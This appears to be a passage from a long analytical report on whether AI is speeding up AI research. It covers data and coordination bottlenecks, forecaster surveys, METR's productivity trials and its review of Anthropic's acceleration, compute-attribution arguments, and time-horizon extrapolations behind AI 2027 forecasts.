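Many of the calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or some other new technology. If a model takes three months to train and each generation has to help design the next, there can be at most four generations a year. A company can't skip this sequence by trying every possible model at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters has at least 2 to the power of ten trillion possible combinations of parameter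 values.

Coordination is another constraint. A million AI researchers are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies of one model tend to share biases, which makes a large team of them less useful. Trammell suspects that one Einstein working with one Bohr could have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

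Trammell's model caps how much research effort a company can use at once, and the cap rises as tools for dividing and combining work improve. If the cap rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard growth model still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating. We can't tell from past growth rates which case applies, because the main constraint in the past was usually the number of researchers.

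Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, probably after a large one-time gain in coordination. New copies of an AI can start with everything the others know, and they don't need years of training to read a colleague's notes. Davidson and Houlden found that training time barely changed their results, which is mildly reassuring for optimists, but this assumes that a company can use its software gains to shorten training runs. Trammell proposes a test in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, to see when extra agents stop helping.

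### Skills that need data from the world

Training data may also limit acceleration. Text and code contain a great deal about programming and mathematics, but much less about how to run a project for a year or notice that a client is unhappy. If AI needs new data from the world to learn such things, faster research doesn't help much, because the data can be collected only as fast as the events it records take place. Ege Erdil, who co-authored the estimates of research returns discussed earlier, is among those who have argued that a lack of good data could hold back AI capabilities.

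The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel held similar doubts until a few months before writing *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. His main evidence is mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has so far shown little sign of asking powerful new questions or founding new fields. But he argues that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method works. Persistence and wide knowledge of neighboring fields may then be enough.

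In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. Automated researchers presumably could too, so the finding supports the sceptics less than it seems to.

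This answers only part of the objection, because better filtering gets more out of existing text but can't supply a skill the text doesn't contain. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering was probably a one-time gain. They see more room for growth in the data companies use after initial training, especially the simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Companies are only beginning to learn how to build these environments well.

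Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can improve on without gaming it. Patel's candidates include how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also expects progress on narrow measures to spread to other tasks, because learning methods are general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

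In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) takes the opposite view, that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. Current systems provide some evidence for both views. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, although it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. Hospitals, banks and courts have additional reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there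 can cause serious harm and regulators want evidence that a system is safe.

Surveys so far are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

But slow adoption by customers limits AI's effects on the economy much more than it limits AI research, because a developer can use its newest model for its own research the day it finishes training. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about slow adoption in hospitals even if progress inside the laboratories accelerated sharply, and neither would be evidence against the other.

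Slow adoption of AI could slow research, because developers would earn less and might be able to buy fewer chips. This effect is weak for now, because investors fund much of developers' spending based on expectations rather than current revenue. Political opposition could affect research more directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

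### How forecasters weighed the limits in 2025

In August 2025 METR published its pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, how likely rapid acceleration was. To make the question precise, it asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would mean progress three times as fast. The participants also said how their answers would change if AI reached certain milestones first:

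| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' median forecast but barely changed the experts'. Both groups thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 was unlikely even with AI this capable. The experts thought it more likely than not only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then. Both groups thought acceleration was most likely to come from improvements made after initial training, and neither expected the supply of chips to speed up much.

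The superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would have arrived and doubted that it would transform energy use, citing physical obstacles and human intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument.

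The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. The forecasts also predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the same question with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, on a podcast released on November 27, 2026. According to the host, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil himself gave a slightly lower estimate of 10% to 20% over the next three years.

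Erdil traced the difference to the software-only explosion. He doubts that AI can keep improving itself through many factors of ten with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. He did not rule this out, but found the evidence for it insufficient. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could come in 2028 or 2029, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects today's weaknesses, such as the large number of examples that models need to learn something, to "melt away relatively quickly" once that happens. He therefore expects the explosion to solve the data shortage that Erdil thinks would limit it.

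Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is much later than Kokotajlo's, but earlier than Erdil suggested in a previous interview with Patel, when he and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance called for serious planning, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it might need a global treaty on superintelligence. They disagreed about whether it was too early to pause AI development, and about how well the good behavior of current models predicts the way much more powerful models would treat people.

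Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts for 2027 differ enough that they can be tested soon. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

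## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on how much AI is speeding up research now. This is hard to measure because no company can repeat the past year without AI and compare the results. Researchers have run trials with individual programmers, surveyed staff, counted lines of code and tracked how quickly new models improve. Their estimates range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, partly because they measured different things.

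### Trials with programmers

The most careful experiment found that AI slowed people down. From February to June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on programming tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks with AI took 19% longer, according to a page about METR by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts had predicted a cut of 38% to 39%. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

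The slowdown finding is out of date, because the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their misjudgment is still relevant, because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own speedup.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with more developers and newer tools, starting in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data was unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. The trial also missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. In a progress report from the same month as that paper,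 METR took the new data as a sign that newer models speed developers up.

This problem will probably get worse, because a randomized trial needs people to do some of their work without AI, and fewer will agree to that as AI becomes more useful.

### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys are easier to run than trials. In one that METR published in May 2026, respondents said that AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked. METR expects speed to overstate value, since people also use AI for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR had reasons to doubt such large numbers, including lower estimates from its own staff. Another reason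 for doubt is that the first trial, which covered March 2025, found a slowdown, although in a different group of people.

Staff at AI companies report much larger gains. Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as without any AI. The poll was informal, conducted on the company's Slack with a fixed list of answers. By October, staff said in similar polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up.

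In an analysis for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had a fourfold labor uplift across everything its technical staff do, including meetings. He guessed that the uplift was about 1.55-fold.

METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR objected that the survey was small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. METR's own studies had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had even counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. People now cite the polls from later in 2026 to show that AI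 is doing a great deal, but if such surveys are too weak to show that AI was not yet doing too much, they are also too weak to show this.

### What eight times as much code implies

Code output can be measured without relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been flat since 2021 but began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting code for engineers to paste. It climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

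In a July 2026 note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much research this extra code might be worth. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps only with code:

research output per person = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8. This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and the rest of the job. However, Kwa found that other values barely change the result, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly:

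| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

In the top row, code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. For them to have produced eight times as much code, AI must make coding 23 times as fast. In the bottom row, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers code most of the day and a smaller speedup explains the same output. The smaller speedup nearly offsets the effect of code being more useful.

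The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code still represents as much useful work as it used to. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1. Researchers also have AI write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5-fold. The same formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa chose 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate but noted that others at METR disagreed.

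Anthropic had said in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. A labor uplift of 2.5 is compatible with this, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa guessed that the overall pace would double at a labor uplift of around 3.5, which might happen within a year or so.

Companies have published other signs of automation that are even harder to convert into a pace of research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In another internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most with tasks like this, where results are easy to check.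 Anthropic has also published a graph of how the share of its research tasks at each level of automation has changed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this graph in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast when AI will do all of the tasks.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of the AI OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about once a month. This estimate measures an input to research rather than its results. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up by less than the increase in its code and experiments.

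### Whether new models improve faster than before

If AI is speeding up research, models should be improving at a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April with four measures of ability: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, an index based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the early part of each record and checked which best predicted the later scores.

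Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines predicted these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies train for. The other three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on vaguer tasks may not have sped up as much.

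A pair of straight lines means that progress switched once to a faster but steady pace, whereas a feedback loop would make the line keep getting steeper. Several steepening curves fitted Epoch's data almost as well as the pair of straight lines, so the data could not rule out a loop, but a one-time change in training methods was enough to explain the data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public benchmarks leave out models that companies have not released. METR saw some of this missing data between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free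 use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The staff did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
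|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Taken at face value, the main analysis means that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic had earlier given figures of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 years' worth in two of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

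The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on the assumed spread of difficulty among tasks. The index has no natural unit, so analysts have to assume that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Different assumptions produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. Since 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, the published scores alone can't establish that the pace of progress has doubled.

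METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing its models with theirs would understate its progress.

METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where important redactions were, but some were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment "much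 more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

Private evidence can change how large the speedup appears. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered a factor above two plausible, but thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. From figures in that version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed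 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called the estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

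Interviewees suggested several causes for the acceleration. One researcher said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, and that people now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic had attributed all the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The acceleration apparently began without AI, though AI could have become the main cause by October.

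The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic simply caught up with a change OpenAI had made earlier. The pace of frontier progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that speedup came from OpenAI's models, and none from Anthropic's. Anthropic's own pace then doubled in late 2025, a change visible even in public scores. Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's speedup, because they weren't good enough at the time, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. This could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since the earlier period would then already include OpenAI's speedup.

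This explains well how the acceleration started, and METR's account of late 2025 easily allows for it. It conflicts more with METR's view of October 2026, which relies on redacted evidence. Future scores should help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic mainly adopted a better training method, its progress should settle at the new pace, whereas a growing contribution from AI should make it speed up again.

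The shape of the recent trend is also uncertain. In April, Anthropic calculated a speedup of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fit the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, because newer unreleased models kept up the faster pace. On dprkay's reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. The speedup over the whole year would then be smaller, but progress would still have been accelerating when METR measured it.

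### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much. As explained earlier, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labor.

Cotra then accounts for research getting harder, which means the uplift has to keep rising just to sustain the faster pace. In the growth model with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, each doubling of software beyond the old trend raises the labor needed by about half. One extra doubling would turn the range of four to nine into roughly six to fourteen. Cotra estimates today's uplift at about ten, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

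Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report. But METR considered those polls very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. The agreement would be more convincing if the calculation were less flexible. Here are four estimates of the labor uplift it takes to double overall progress:

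| Source of the estimate | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa, July 2026 | about 3.5 |
| Cotra, at the start of the acceleration | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, after several months of it | about 10 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 |

Kwa's figure is the lowest because he applied a formula for software progress to progress as a whole, without accounting for the part that comes from chips. Anthropic said in April that doubling its pace of progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff were reporting, but it did not publish the calculation. If Anthropic was right and the relationship follows a simple power law, a twelvefold uplift would speed up progress only about 1.6 times. Anthropic's rule, METR's doubling and the staff's estimate are therefore inconsistent unless something besides labor contributed a lot.

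### How much came from extra experiments

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that compute for experiments is the missing contribution. If AI lets researchers devise and code ideas much faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its public statements did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

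Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labor slightly more weight than compute:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labor k times as productive, and the company responds by multiplying its experiment compute by k. Software progress then becomes k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k times as fast. Counted in doublings, 55% of the speedup comes from labor and 45% from compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, splits the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI in the same proportions, with 44 percentage points from AI and 36 from compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

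This difference has a large effect on the estimated speedup. Lifland and colleagues, who sharply shortened their forecasts because of METR's assessment, calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. With a share of 44%, it would be about 1.36 times as fast.

Tadepalli's argument also weakens the case for the tenfold labor uplift. Under Cotra's square-root rule, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor only if experiment compute stays on its old trend. If compute grows as much as labor does, two to three times as much of both is enough. Staff would then be overestimating their own speedup by even more than the sceptics thought.

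Comments by Anthropic's researchers suggest that they are running many more experiments. Barlark quotes one as saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another as saying that code is no longer a bottleneck, which leaves only ideas and compute. These comments make it plausible that the compute used for experiments has been growing, but the 44% comes from an assumption about how a sensible company would behave, not from a record of how many chips Anthropic's researchers used.

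The result depends most on the price of extra compute. Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs as much as the last, which is probably false, since Anthropic has to buy the chip or divert it from training or customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic will have added less compute, and AI's share is larger. But AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold each time Anthropic doubled its supply. If labor and experiments are complements, as the researchers' comments suggest, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

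Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to its researchers. For AI to account for the full 80%, the company would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe, because how to divide compute is among the most important decisions such companies make.

AI's share of software progress also depends on the relative weights given to labor and compute. If labor counted for 90% of progress, AI's share would be 72%. Tadepalli rejects this split because, on Epoch's estimates, AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, and they would presumably spend more on whichever contributed more. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for two thirds of research input, which would reduce AI's share to about 27%.

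Whether to attribute the extra compute to AI depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, it would have had neither the ideas nor the chips without AI, and METR's 80% is a fair answer to how much AI changed. But Tadepalli's lower figure is more relevant to the question of a software intelligence explosion, because the part of the speedup that came from extra experiments can continue only while Anthropic keeps getting more chips.

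## How forecasting models turn trends into dates

To forecast when AI will take over research, a forecaster needs more than an estimate of how much AI speeds up research today. The forecaster has to choose a measure of AI ability, estimate how fast it is rising, and decide what level AI must reach to take over the work. The simplest models extend the trend in a straight line. The most elaborate simulate an AI company whose own systems speed up its research, and they need dozens of inputs, many of them guesses.

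### Extending the time horizon trend

Many of these forecasts start from METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as spotting the shell script among four file names. A harder one, making a trading simulator run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and for most tasks METR used the average time of the successful ones as the task's length. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve:

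chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. METR fits h and β to the agent's successes and failures. The value of β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because the expression inside σ is zero when t equals h.

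METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds in 2019, and o3's was 110 minutes in 2025. On the fitted line, horizons doubled every 207 days. At 80% reliability, horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks and increased their number to 228. The doubling time now depended on both the tasks and the starting year:

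| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grew faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, but the new tasks made the acceleration look larger. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

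The choice between these rates matters more than almost anything else in a projection. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which makes similar projections, counts a work-month as 167 hours and a work-year as 2,000. Opus 4.5 was therefore about five doublings short of a work-month and eight and a half short of a work-year:

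| Doubling time | Horizon of one work-month | Horizon of one work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

A forecaster who wants 80% reliability has to add about 2.3 doublings, which take seven months at the fastest rate and fifteen at the slowest. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings.

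Past data can't settle which rate will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes the faster trend since 2024 largely to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizable share of all compute. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026, which relied mostly on the slower long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

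### How far to trust the line

The newest points on METR's graph are the least reliable, because a model that solves nearly all the tasks gives METR little to fit a curve to. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Small statistical choices also affect the newest points more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

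The slope of the trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks. If it had, its time estimates for those tasks would be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

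Equal steps on the graph may also not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A straight line can still predict the next few horizons, but whether progress is "really" exponential has no clear answer.

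The line also describes tasks that a computer can score. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

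*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from whose time the companies count. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on METR's own programming jobs, and that AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

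A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed that size and the horizon doubled every four months, real work would lag the graph by 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the lag will grow, because the graph's slope is too steep for the work that forecasters care about.

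### The curve behind AI 2027

The forecasters behind AI 2027 published a timelines model with the scenario in April 2025. The model forecast when AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone, which is stricter than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder does as much work as 30 times the company's number of programmers would, if each were as good as the company's best programmer and 30 times as fast. The simpler of the model's two versions extended the horizon trend to a level the forecasters judged sufficient for this milestone, and allowed for AI speeding up progress along the way.

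The authors gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. Their reason was that longer tasks may need fewer new skills. Someone who can run a one-month project can probably run a two-month one, while going from one day to two may be a bigger step. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

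T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Going from half an hour to a work-year takes about twelve doublings. With a first doubling of five months, small changes in d have a large effect:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a work-year horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 10% shorter | 3 years | 4.2 years |
| The same | 5 years | never |
| 10% longer | 8.9 years | never |

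With its other inputs at their medians, the 2025 model forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027 on the accelerating curve and for September 2028 on the exponential one.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique in June 2025, much of it about this curve. If each doubling is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, wherever it starts. The forecast therefore hardly depends on how capable AI is today. In the example above, starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter delays reaching a work-year by only nine months, compared with more than four years on an ordinary exponential. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly and that the authors had given too little evidence for it, considering how much it influenced their result.

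Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the curve. The AI Futures Project repeated the main defense in December. AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such AI ever arrives, the trend has to shoot upward at some point. This is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but not that it will do so soon or that 10% is a better choice than 3%. The data up to March 2025 fitted an exponential much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Even Kokotajlo, who favors the accelerating curve on theoretical grounds, doubted that the faster growth since 2024 was evidence for it. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, and reinforcement learning offered a simpler explanation.

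The project later found faults in the model that moved the date more than the curve did. The 2025 model assumed that if AI doubled the productivity of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, ignoring that ideas get harder to find. A bug overstated the contribution of AI that could do only part of the work, and the model left out experiment compute. Correcting for partial automation delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years. Including experiment compute, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and updating other inputs each added about a year. With median inputs and the same accelerating curve, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

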